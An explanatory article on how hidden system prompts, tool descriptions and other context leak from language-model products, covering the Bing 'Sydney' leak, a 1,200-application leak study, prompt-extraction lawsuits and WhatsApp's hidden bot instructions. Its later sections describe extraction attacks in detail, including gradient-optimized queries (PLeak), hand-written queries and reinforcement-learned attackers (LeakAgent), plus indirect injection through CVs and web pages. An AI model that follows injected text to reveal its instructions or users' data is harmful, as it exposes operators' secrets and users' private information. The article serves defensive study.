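# Extraction of hidden system prompts and context from language models

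## What a deployed model reads and who can question it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build products on these models by writing instructions for them, supplying documents and connecting them to other software. Much of this material reaches the model without appearing on the user's screen. Extraction means getting a model to output this hidden text, or text it memorized in training. Users have done this since at least September 2022, often by typing ordinary sentences. Judging what a product will keep secret requires knowing what the model reads and who can ask for it.

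### One request, from the chat window to the reply

When a customer types "Can I move my flight to Friday?" to an airline's support assistant, those seven words are a small part of what the model receives. The application, which is the airline's own software, sits between the chat window and the model and assembles the rest.

It begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and is placed before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. Here the operator is the airline, and the instructions might set the tone, the refund policy and the subjects to avoid. Next come descriptions of tools, which are functions the model can ask the application to run, such as looking up a booking. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, the current documentation for developers using its Claude models, a tool definition consists of a name, a plain-text description and a specification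 of the inputs, with optional examples. Anthropic asks developers for very detailed descriptions, with at least three or four sentences for each tool. Its interface then combines the tool definitions and any system prompt the operator wrote into a single system prompt, which therefore contains more than the operator's own text.

The application may also search the airline's fare rules and copy the best-matching passages into the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for one request. Adding documents relevant to a question in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some assistants also add stored memories, such as a note from an earlier conversation that this customer travels with a wheelchair. The context also includes the earlier turns of the chat and the new message, which usually comes near the end, though the order varies by product. Hidden context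 is any part of this text that the user is not shown.

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation from a company that distributes openly available models, shows most clearly how the pieces become one text. The application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant). A template turns the list into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), with special marker tokens at the boundaries between messages. The model learned this convention from examples in training. Hugging Face shows two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers, and warns that either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If the application leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

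Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, put the whole arrangement into one line:

f(q) = f_θ(p ⊕ q)

Here q is the user's query, p the system prompt, ⊕ the joining of two texts, f_θ the model and f the application as the user sees it. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, selects one, appends it and repeats the process until it produces a token that means "end". The application then passes the result to the user. Tools, documents and memories lengthen the joined text but do not change this process. Because the model's weights do not change between requests, the application has to send the system prompt with every query. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompt to the program logic of ordinary software, with the model as a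 general-purpose engine that runs it. The comparison holds up well, except that users can sometimes get a system prompt by asking the model for it, which is not usually possible with the program logic of ordinary software.

### Hidden from the user, not from the model

A system prompt is "hidden" in the sense that the application does not display it, but the model still has to use it for its instructions to affect the answer. The model often has to repeat what it reads, too. A customer who asks about the change fee wants the sentence from the fare rules nearly verbatim. The model performs the same operation on the same sequence of tokens whether it quotes a fare rule to a customer or the system prompt to a stranger.

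The mathematics has no place for the difference either. Write the system prompt as tokens p₁ to pₙ. In the notation of Hui and colleagues, lightly simplified, the probability that the reply reproduces the prompt is

Pr(p | p ⊕ q) = ∏ᵢ Pr(pᵢ | p ⊕ q, p₁, …, pᵢ₋₁)

that is, the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. No term drops to zero because its token came from a confidential passage. Training can make the product very small for most queries, and the instruction hierarchy (training a model to put system instructions above user text when they conflict) pushes in that direction. An extractor needs only a query for which the product is large, and can look for one by hand or by automated search.

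An instruction in the system prompt that forbids disclosure only adds more tokens to the same sequence. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 public applications on six commercial platforms and found that about 52% of those that leaked their system prompts had included such instructions. The instructions therefore fail often, but how much they help can't be judged without the matching share for applications that did not leak.

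In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, an administrator can by contrast attach policies to a table that limit which rows each user's queries return, as PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes. If the airline kept its bookings this way, a customer who queried someone else's booking would get nothing back, however they worded the query. By default a table has no policies, and anyone with access to it can read every row. Once a policy exists, the database checks who is asking and which row they want before it returns the row.

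The model itself has no step at which an access check could run. The application around it can run one before a text enters the context and another after the model replies. The first can be as reliable as the database's own check, because a booking that the application never fetched is not in the context and cannot be extracted. The second has to recognize the secret in whatever form the model has put it.

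In prompt injection, a language model follows text from a user or a document in place of the developer's instructions. This resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send commands and data to the database separately. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for a similar separation of instructions from data in language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a language model has no separate categories of instruction and data and only predicts the next token. He concludes that developers may never eliminate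 prompt injection in the way they can eliminate SQL injection. His engineering argument from how the models work falls short of a proof, and he grants that measures such as marking the data sections can make injection harder. But the argument does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an attacker cannot extract a text through wording alone.

### The first demonstrations

Extraction turned up almost as soon as people began to build products on these models. On 11 September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 followed instructions in the text it was supposed to translate instead of translating it. The next day Willison, a software developer, proposed the name "prompt injection" and showed that the same trick could make the model print its own instructions. He remarked that a carefully written prompt might become a start-up's main asset.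 Within days a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and users got it to publicly state its instructions, which were to respond positively and speak as "we".

The workshop paper *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, November 2022) defined "prompt leaking" as a category of attack, alongside "goal hijacking", in which the attacker makes the model print a text of the attacker's choosing. Perez and Ribeiro tried simple handwritten inputs on GPT-3, using 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Goal hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts and prompt leaking in up to 23.6%. The leaking rate depended heavily on wording. Of the three wordings compared, the weakest worked 2.9% of the time and the middle one 12.1%. GPT-3 is long out of date, so its rates are weak evidence about present models. The spread between wordings is the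 more durable result, since a tester who had tried only the weakest would have thought the prompts fairly safe. Perez and Ribeiro also pointed out that GPT-3 picks its tokens partly at random, so repeated attempts can help an unskilled attacker.

Three months later, a case involving Bing Chat made the subject widely known. Microsoft presented Bing Chat, a search assistant built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, obtained its initial instructions by typing a plain request into the chat, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023). The instructions gave the assistant the codename Sydney and directed it not to disclose that name. Another line, which Willison (2023) reproduced on 9 February, directed it to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential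 and permanent".

Language models also invent text, so a plausible list of rules did not prove that Liu had the real one. But Marvin von Hagen, another student, got the same list by a different approach, and on 14 February a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that it was genuine. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* also reports the confirmation. By then Liu's first wording had stopped working, but Ars Technica reported that he reached the instructions again by another method. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* mentions that the blogger Shawn Wang had exposed the prompts of Notion AI, the assistant in a note-taking product, by the same kind of attack.

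### Private text outside the context

Bing's rules were in the context of every conversation. Two other stores of private text normally are not, and the two behave quite differently.

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts close in meaning get lists that lie close together. To prepare for retrieval, the airline's application cuts the fare rules into passages, computes an embedding for each, and stores the embeddings in a database, usually beside the passages or with pointers to them. When a question arrives, the application computes an embedding for it too, finds the nearest stored ones and copies the matching passages into the context. The language model receives the words of those passages and never the stored numbers. (Papers on language models, *PLEAK* among them, also use "embedding" for the vector that stands for a single token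 inside the model, which is another matter.)

Because the store sits outside the model, the airline can manage it like any other database. It can delete an entry, or restrict a search to the entries that a given customer may see, and the next request will reflect the change. Someone could also steal the store. Its numbers carry information about the text behind them, even though they look meaningless. Researchers use the term "inversion" for reconstructing a text from something computed from it.

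Fine-tuning data consists of examples used to train an existing model further for a particular use. The airline might choose several thousand past conversations in which its staff answered well. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine its predictions, so that the tokens of each example become more probable given the tokens before them. The airline can then erase the file and the model will work as before. But it cannot find one conversation in the weights and remove it, or attach a permission to it, because each example shifted numbers that the others shifted too. To remove a conversation reliably, the airline has to train the model again without it. Every user queries the same weights, so the weights cannot be filtered by customer. If the model has memorized an example, it can output the text even when none of it is in the context.

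Platforms that serve one model to many applications have a further reason not to change its weights. Yang and colleagues point out that changing them for one application risks making the others worse. This helps explain why so much of what operators want to protect is in the prompt.

### Who can ask, and with what access

Slides by Vassilev at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list what attackers on machine-learning systems may control or reach: the training set, the model, the source code, or only the ability to send queries. Most work on hidden prompts assumes the last of these, known as black-box access, in which the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights or internal values. Every customer of a public assistant has this access.

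| Who | Access | Text within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Curious user | The ordinary chat window | System prompt, tool descriptions, documents fetched for their own questions |
| Competitor | The same, with more time, money and automation | The same, above all the system prompt |
| Another tenant | Their own account on a system that several customers share | Other customers' documents or memories, if the application mixes them |
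| Someone who plants text | The ability to write a web page, email or file that the assistant will read | Whatever else is in the context when a victim's assistant reads it |
| Thief of stored vectors | A copy of the embedding database | The texts behind the embeddings |

The curious user and the competitor differ only in motive and effort, and a service cannot easily tell them apart. Developers do worry about the competitor. Hui and colleagues found that developers had set the system prompt to confidential in 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%) on Poe, a platform that hosts assistants built by outside developers. Their concern has some basis, because every leaked prompt that Yang and colleagues examined contained the core task specification and operating rules, enough for a rival to rebuild the application's functions. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send unlimited queries.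 A real service can cap the number, which makes extraction harder for a competitor but makes little difference if the first attempt succeeds.

A tenant is one of several customers or users who share a system. Tenants may not need a trick to get each other's data. If the airline's application searches all customers' files without filtering by account, an innocent question can return a stranger's itinerary. Shared infrastructure can also leak information through a side channel, such as the time a reply takes, even if no answer contains any of the secret text.

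Someone who plants text for a model to read may never have an account with the service. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's AI assistant then reads and follows. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, Willison (2023) relayed a demonstration in which a web page open in the user's browser made Bing Chat draw personal information out of that user. The victim in this case is the user, whose text is at risk as much as the operator's. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) distinguishes this third party from a malicious user and notes that the malicious user has no need for stealth, while the third party may have to work under tighter constraints. For example, the third party does not see the reply and so depends on an outgoing channel, such as a tool that sends email.

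The thief of stored vectors never questions the assistant, so refusals, query limits and output filters don't apply. The thief can spend months inverting the vectors on their own computers, where the airline's logs don't record the activity.

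## Listing the hidden context and what its exposure would cost

The harm to an operator from exposure of a hidden text ranges from negligible to ruinous. The operator's first step is therefore to list every hidden text, along with who may see it and what would happen if a stranger published it.

It is better to base the list on several complete requests, recorded exactly as the application sends them to the model, than on the developer's prompt file, which lacks whatever the application adds when a request arrives. The recording needs as much protection as the most sensitive text in it. Stores outside the context, such as an embedding database or a fine-tuned model, also belong on the list.

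### An invented clinic

A hypothetical clinic has an assistant that answers patients' questions and books their appointments. The assistant has a system prompt, a key to the booking system, policy documents, patients' notes, and a model that the clinic fine-tuned on past chats. The clinic classifies each item as publishable, embarrassing, commercially valuable, or never to be placed in context.

| Item | Who may see it | If a stranger published it | Class |
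|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt: tone, opening hours, emergency advice | Anyone | Nothing | Publishable |
| System prompt: a rule not to mention specialist waiting times unless asked | Staff | Bad press, and a fair question about the rule | Embarrassing |
| System prompt: screening questions that the nurses refined over a year | Staff | A rival clinic copies them | Commercially valuable |
| Booking-system key | Nobody; only the application uses it | Strangers read and cancel appointments until the clinic revokes the key | Never in context |
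| Policies written for patients | Anyone | Nothing | Publishable |
| Internal policies, such as when to waive a fee | Staff | Patients quote the waiver rules at the front desk | Embarrassing |
| Patient notes | That patient and the treating staff | A lasting loss of privacy, and legal trouble | Never in the context of anyone else's request |
| Past chats in the fine-tuned model | The patients concerned and some staff | The same as for the notes | Never in context, and not in shared weights either |

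The lines of the system prompt belong in different classes, so a clinic that marked the whole file "confidential" would not learn which ones to move or rewrite. The key is the easiest item to deal with because the model never needs it. When the model requests a booking, the application can add the key to its own call to the booking system.

The notes are harder to leave out, because an assistant that can't read them is much less useful. The clinic can let the application fetch only the logged-in patient's notes. But those notes may contain remarks a doctor meant only for colleagues, such as a suspicion of violence at home. The clinic should list such remarks separately and keep them out. A login check can't protect chats used to fine-tune the model, so the clinic has to decide before training which ones it could accept seeing quoted.

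Whether the operator can undo the damage matters as much as its size. The clinic can revoke a leaked key within minutes and rewrite an embarrassing rule in an afternoon, but it can't make a patient's leaked diagnosis private again.

A leaked prompt can also cause harm indirectly by helping an attacker carry out further attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a published flaw in Windsurf, an AI coding tool, that let an attacker use details from the leaked prompt to exploit a poorly protected URL-reading tool and steal configuration files. The URL-reading tool would have needed fixing even if the prompt had stayed secret. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 vulnerability report on an email assistant, in which crafted inputs exposed the system prompt and bypassed the assistant's controls.

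### How often prompts leak, and what they contain

Earlier studies of leaking covered at most a few hundred applications on a single platform. In their June 2026 measurement, Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and subject. They collected ready-made queries from open-source security communities and sent each query to each application ten times, because a model's answers vary.

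Yang and colleagues counted 1,064 leaking applications among the 1,200, or 88.7%. Rates on the six platforms ranged from 81.0% to 93.5%. The researchers withheld which platform had which rate, but secrets would be unsafe even on the one with the lowest. About 550 of the leaking applications, or 52%, had instructions against disclosure.

| Content of the leaked prompts | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
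|---|---|---|
| Core task and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as the names and inputs of tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data, including home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys to other services | 1.6% | 17 |
| Sensitive internal instructions | 0.8% | 9 |

The leaks exposed things like keys in 17 of 1,064 applications, so "often", the word used in the paper's abstract, is a strong one. Each case can still be serious. The developer of a popular travel planner had put a key for Amap, a Chinese map service, into the prompt so that the assistant could plan routes, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense. The internal instructions came mostly from one platform and included its rules for defending the model against manipulation,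 which would help an attacker design inputs that get around them.

The percentages are small mostly because few developers had put such things in their prompts. For an operator whose prompt does contain a key, the chance of it leaking is much closer to the overall leak rate than to 1.6%.

That rate depends on how Yang and colleagues decided that an output was the real prompt. They asked the developer when they could reach one. Otherwise, they treated an output as a candidate if at least seven of the ten repetitions of a query gave consistent content, and counted it as a leak if two researchers who read the logs separately both agreed. But a model that plays a recipe assistant can invent a plausible prompt for a recipe assistant, and it may well invent much the same prompt each time because all ten repetitions share one query and one hidden context. In these cases, the two researchers had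 no original to compare it with.

Yang and colleagues informed 368 developers directly. If each had one application in the sample, developers could have confirmed at most about 35% of the leaks. The true rate may therefore be lower than 88.7%, but the published figures aren't enough to determine by how much. Identical wording in response to quite different queries would have been better evidence, as it was for Bing Chat, and so would a checkable detail like the Amap key, which its developer invalidated after the warning. The true rate could also be higher, because the study used only ready-made queries, and optimized ones might have worked on some of the remaining 136 applications.

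The rates may not carry over to a product that a company built in-house with output filters, because the sample came from marketplaces where outside developers publish assistants, many of them little more than a prompt.

All six vendors acknowledged the findings. Alibaba and Baidu rated them medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid or credited the team under their bug bounty schemes. The other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues don't fit such schemes well because they are not separate bugs that a developer can fix directly. At publication, Yang and colleagues were still waiting to hear what the platforms would change. Many developers were surprised that users could obtain their prompts. Some then removed personal details or revoked keys, which they could do without waiting for the platform.

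### Property or public text

People who build on language models disagree about how much the rest of a prompt is worth. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property. More than half of the applications on Poe are set to confidential, so their developers presumably agree. People also sell prompts on a marketplace called PromptBase.

Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024. In May 2025, xAI put the prompts of its Grok assistant on GitHub after an unauthorized change had made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated answers. Public collections also hold prompts that users extracted from well-known products, so secrecy for those products is already partly lost.

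Much of the disagreement comes from the companies' different positions. A rival who reads Claude's prompt still doesn't have Claude itself, but a start-up that rents the same model as its competitors may have little of its own besides its prompt, documents and customers. Even a developer who values a prompt highly can write it on the assumption that it will leak, because the prompt's value is no evidence that a model can protect it.

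The start-up might instead hope for legal protection. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for medical professionals, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and its co-founder Louis Mullie in a federal court in Massachusetts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get into the tool and then prompting it to reveal its system prompt. In its complaint, OpenEvidence described the inputs as repeated cyberattacks. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the case perhaps the most closely watched trade-secret suit in the state and reports that OpenEvidence counted the prompt among its "crown jewels".

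Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret must draw value from not being generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act treats misrepresentation as an improper means and reverse engineering as a proper one. Someone who poses as a doctor to question a chatbot is arguably doing both. Lawyers at the firm Troutman (2025) asked whether details that a model freely provides can still qualify as a trade secret. A defendant could also cite measurements like that of Yang and colleagues, arguing that a prompt is readily ascertainable if ready-made queries work on most applications. The owner would answer that easy extraction can still be improper, particularly if the person used a false identity.

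No court has decided the point. In Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the defendants argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or properly alleged that anyone had misappropriated one. Doximity, another competitor, then bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit on 23 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). OpenEvidence withdrew "without prejudice", so it could sue again, and it planned to press the same allegations in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June. A third suit, against Veracity Health, was settled about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

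The Doximity case went furthest. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's executives and employees had posed as doctors to get into its system and tried to extract confidential information from the chatbot. Doximity denied this and countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but pursued claims for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, according to the Taiwanese news report *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026). In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims to proceed. The companies settled in October 2026, while they were still exchanging evidence, as *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reported. They asked the court to dismiss all claims permanently.

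Operators can learn only a little from this. The contract and computer-fraud claims survived longer than the trade-secret claim, so clear terms of service and effective checks on who opens an account may help more in court than writing "confidential" in a prompt. The lawyer Sarah Tishler, whom 何 cites, also stressed the terms of service. But a lawsuit comes after the leak, and the operator must find out who did it.

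Companies also keep instructions hidden for reasons other than commercial value, as a case involving WhatsApp showed in the same month. On 8 October 2026, Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social-media posts, found instructions to an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. The instructions did not appear on a reader's screen, but Redact could read them in the code without extracting anything from a model. Redact's founder describes the find in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). Redact then read all 545 pages that the help centre linked to and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them.

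Cornelißen (2026) points out in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* that most of the blocks were harmless. They explained, for example, that refunds for a paid version go through the app store. But two stood out: hidden text on the page about deleting an account instructed the support chatbot not to recommend any data-protection authority or other regulator, and hidden text on the page about reporting and blocking instructed it not to cite privacy laws once a user had mentioned lawyers or legal action. Yet in its own privacy policy for Europe, WhatsApp tells users they may complain to a regulator and names the law that gives them that right.

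Redact has an interest in such a story, but WIRED reporters independently found the text in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026). A WhatsApp spokesman told them that the blocks were meant for the company's support chatbot and had reached the public code through a bug, since fixed. He said the company wants its support bots to advise on WhatsApp's features, not give legal advice. That is reasonable, since a chatbot can get the law wrong, but it hardly explains why the bot should not mention that a regulator exists. The archived pages show the instructions WhatsApp gave the bot, but not how often it followed them.

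In the clinic's table these two instructions would count as embarrassing, and their owner removed them by 18 October. They also mattered to users, because someone who couldn't delete an account had a practical interest in knowing that the assistant was instructed to leave out a remedy. This is the best argument for publishing instructions that affect what users learn about their rights. It doesn't extend to keys or patient notes, which no user needs to judge whether the assistant is treating them fairly. If an operator would be ashamed to have a rule made public, changing the rule is usually easier than hiding it.

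### From the system prompt to everything hidden

OWASP, a non-profit whose lists of common security risks many developers use as checklists, has also moved towards the view that prompts should be fit to publish. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications included "System Prompt Leakage". The new edition replaces that entry with "Hidden Context Exposure". It came out on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The security company Invicti explains that the entry now covers any hidden operational context. An article SC Media produced with OWASP lists system prompts, developer instructions, policy information and tool schemas (tool definitions) as examples.

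The change follows from how applications have grown. SC Media attributes the revision of the whole list to the spread of retrieval and of agents, which are assistants that act through tools. When an application was only a prompt and a chat window, protecting the prompt covered nearly everything the developer had written. An agent may also read long tool descriptions and rules from several sources, and these can disclose just as much. WhatsApp's instructions, for example, were in the help pages, where a developer guarding only "the system prompt" would not have looked.

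The entry fell from seventh place to eighth, which is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk. OWASP bases its ranking mainly on a vote among practitioners, and this year it checked the vote against 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti. Prompt injection ranked first, although it would not have made the list on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer clean cases reach the public databases.

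Anyone checking a supplier's claims should also look at the other entries on the list, because a supplier could truthfully report that it had dealt with Hidden Context Exposure and still show one patient another patient's file. The new entry's examples are instructions and tool descriptions. The clinic's patient notes would fit better under "Sensitive Information Disclosure", second on the list, and a stolen embedding database under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", ninth.

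According to SC Media, OWASP advises assuming that someone could discover the instructions themselves, storing no credentials, tokens or other secrets in them, and never relying on them as the only control over what each user may do. The clinic's prompt might, for instance, tell the assistant to discuss an appointment only with the patient concerned. The clinic could safely make that rule public, provided that the booking system itself checks which patient has logged in before it returns an appointment.

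## How well optimized queries recover system prompts

Yang and colleagues extracted system prompts from most of the 1,200 applications they tested, using only queries that others had already published. An attacker can also run an automated search for queries that better meet a stated objective, which are called optimized queries. An operator whose prompt resists the published queries still needs to know how much more an optimized query would recover.

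### What the search maximizes

The quantity at stake is the probability that a model, given a hidden prompt followed by a query, outputs that prompt. An attacker does not have the hidden prompt, so Hui and colleagues use stand-ins, a collection of system prompts they already know, and look for one query that makes a model repeat all of them. In the notation used earlier, their method PLeak searches for the query q that minimizes

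L(q) = − ∑ₚ (1/nₚ) log Pr(p | p ⊕ q)

The sum runs over every prompt p in the collection, and nₚ is the number of tokens in p. ⊕ joins two texts, so Pr(p | p ⊕ q) is the probability just described. The minus sign turns a high probability into a low loss L. Dividing by nₚ keeps a few long prompts from dominating the total.

Searches of this kind come from research on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful content that its developer trained it to refuse. Hui and colleagues point out that extraction has a much stricter target. Many texts would count as harmful instructions on a given subject, but only one is an exact copy of the prompt. If a model gets each token of a 97-token prompt right with a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the whole prompt in about 38% of replies. At 90% per token, that falls to about one reply in 27,000. A rival who only wants to copy the product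 can still use a prompt with a few wrong words, so exact match understates some of the damage.

The early tokens of a reply matter most because every later token depends on them. Once the model has written the first sentence of the system prompt, it is very likely to continue with the second, because the same passage is in its context. A reply that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. PLeak therefore first searches for queries that elicit the openings of the known prompts, then extends the target to their full length.

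Measurements inside three small open models fit this account. Yang and colleagues ran 200,000 combinations of prompt, instruction and query on each model. They compared how much attention (the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one) the model gave to the query and to an instruction against disclosure. When extraction succeeded, the query tended to receive more attention than the instruction from the first token of the reply, and when it failed, the amounts were closer to equal. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that attention decides the outcome.

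PLeak's search uses gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if the attacker replaced a given token of the query. Computing them requires the model's weights, which commercial services do not provide, so the attacker runs the search on a local model and sends the finished query to the service. The query can work on a model that was not used in the search, probably because it had to succeed on many different prompts and therefore exploits a tendency that language models share, such as continuing or repeating text in the context.

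In Hui and colleagues' tests, queries optimized on Meta's LLaMA-2 recovered the complete prompt from three other models in 92% to 100% of cases. The lowest rate for any pair of models was 63%. Transfer between different kinds of prompt was less reliable. Queries optimized on prompts for classifying film reviews recovered 99.5% of similarly built prompts about financial news, but queries optimized on short question-answering prompts recovered only 23% of the film-review prompts. Wrongly guessing the type of prompt may therefore reduce an attacker's success more than wrongly guessing the model.

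### What plain requests achieve

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured how well an attacker can extract prompts without any such search. They wrote five simple queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They sent all 105 to ten models, but sent GPT-4 only the 15 that had worked best in development. Running the full set against one prompt on GPT-4 would have cost less than a dollar. The hidden prompts came from three public collections: 500 machine-written task instructions, 200 opening messages that users had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 role descriptions resembling those in real applications.

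An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear verbatim somewhere in the recovered text, and an approximate match required at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order. Averaged over the three collections, approximate matches ranged from 68% on Alpaca-7B, a small early model, to 95% on the largest Llama 2 chat model. The queries recovered 86% of GPT-4's prompts approximately and 63% exactly. The gap was wider on one version of the open model Vicuna, at 94% and 43%, partly because a changed capital letter rules out an exact match.

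Llama 2 chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked most of their prompts, even though they receive markers that should in principle let them tell the system prompt from the user's message. More capable models might leak more because they are better at following an attacker's instructions. Zhang and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between leakage and scores on a standard knowledge test (r = 0.28), but with only eleven models, this could easily be chance.

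An attacker can often tell a real prompt from an invented one, even without the original to check against. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the prompt a reply contained, based on the agreement among replies to different queries. When this estimate was above 90%, the guess was right more than nine times in ten on every model except Alpaca, where it was right about eight times in ten. The recovered prompts also helped the researchers identify the underlying model, which they picked correctly from six candidates for 72% of 60 simulated services.

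### Searching on a local model

PLeak (2024) recovered system prompts far better than hand-written queries did. Hui and colleagues tested it on 50 Poe applications whose developers had made their system prompts public, so that they could check what they recovered. The prompts averaged 97 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph.

| Queries | Exact match | Whole prompt somewhere in the recovered text |
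|---|---|---|
| PLeak, several queries | 68% | 72% |
| PLeak, one query | 42% | 60% |
| Hand-written, from Zhang and colleagues | 20% | 24% |
| Hand-written, from Perez and Ribeiro | 2% | 16% |
| AutoDAN, a jailbreak optimizer adapted to extraction | 18% | 26% |
| GCG, another adapted jailbreak optimizer | 8% | 10% |

Exact match is stricter here than in the earlier study, because the recovered text must equal the prompt apart from punctuation, so any added text counts as a failure. With several queries, PLeak keeps only the text the replies share, which removes stray remarks. This probably explains why the extra queries raised the first column more than the second.

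The table overstates what the search itself contributed. PLeak's queries on Poe also included an addition meant to defeat output filters. Hui and colleagues attribute about 50 percentage points in the second column to this addition. If that is right, PLeak without it would have done no better than the stronger hand-written set.

The team also ran PLeak on its own computers against five models, with five collections of prompts, and reached an average exact match of 82%. Those models, GPT-J, OPT, Falcon, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, date from 2021 to 2023. Their age affects both PLeak's recovery rates and its lead over hand-written queries. GPT-J and OPT were built to continue text and had no training in following requests, so a request in plain English has little effect on them. On the film-review prompts, Perez and Ribeiro's hand-written queries recovered nothing from GPT-J, while PLeak recovered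 everything. The gap was smaller on Vicuna, which had been tuned on users' conversations. The same hand-written queries recovered 53% exactly, compared with 70% for PLeak. Today's assistants are far more like Vicuna than GPT-J in this respect.

Recovery also depends on how the service picks tokens. Against LLaMA-2, PLeak's exact match was 97% when the system searched for the most probable reply as a whole and 56% when it chose tokens partly at random, as chat products commonly do.

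A year later, hand-written queries exceeded PLeak's published results. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) reported exact-match rates on a collection of role prompts of 87% on Llama, compared with PLeak's 73%, and 72% on Falcon, compared with PLeak's 60%. They took PLeak's numbers from its paper and tested their own queries on newer versions of both models, so the gain may be due as much to the models' better instruction-following as to the wording of the queries.

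Das and colleagues also tested OpenAI's models, counting an attempt as successful if the semantic similarity between the reply and the prompt was at least 0.9. Their best query for each of three prompt collections succeeded on 87% to 99% of prompts with GPT-4. The later GPT-4.1 was more resistant but still vulnerable, with success rates of 41% to 80%.

### Learning from the target's replies

An attacker without access to the target's weights can still search for effective queries by trying them on the target and learning from the replies. *LeakAgent* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small open language model to do this. The attacking model writes a query, the target replies, and a program scores the reply by its similarity to the hidden prompt. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacking model more likely to write queries that score well. Scoring requires knowing the hidden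 prompt, so the researchers trained on prompts they had installed themselves. Anyone with a developer account can do the same on most commercial models and then try the resulting queries on other people's applications.

Nie and colleagues give the attacking model partial credit, based on how many word changes separate the reply from the prompt. If they rewarded only perfect copies, the model would get no reward at first and so learn nothing. A model trained this way also tends to settle on a single successful query, so they add randomness to the start of each query and give a bonus for queries unlike the earlier successes. Without the bonus, the average score on one target fell by 10%.

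LeakAgent was trained on 88 system prompts and tested on 58 others. The average similarity between the recovered and actual prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.745 on GPT-4o, compared with 0.471 for hand-written queries. On the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.640 and 0.311. On Claude 3 Haiku the gain was slight, from 0.489 to 0.530. On Llama 3.1 70B, LeakAgent scored 0.784, but a simpler method that randomly altered existing queries scored 0.795.

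The measure favours LeakAgent because it resembles the reward used in training. On ROUGE, an older measure of shared word sequences, LeakAgent's lead over hand-written queries disappeared on Llama 3.1 70B (0.730 against 0.729) but remained large on GPT-4o. Training was also unstable, and some runs failed depending on the random starting point.

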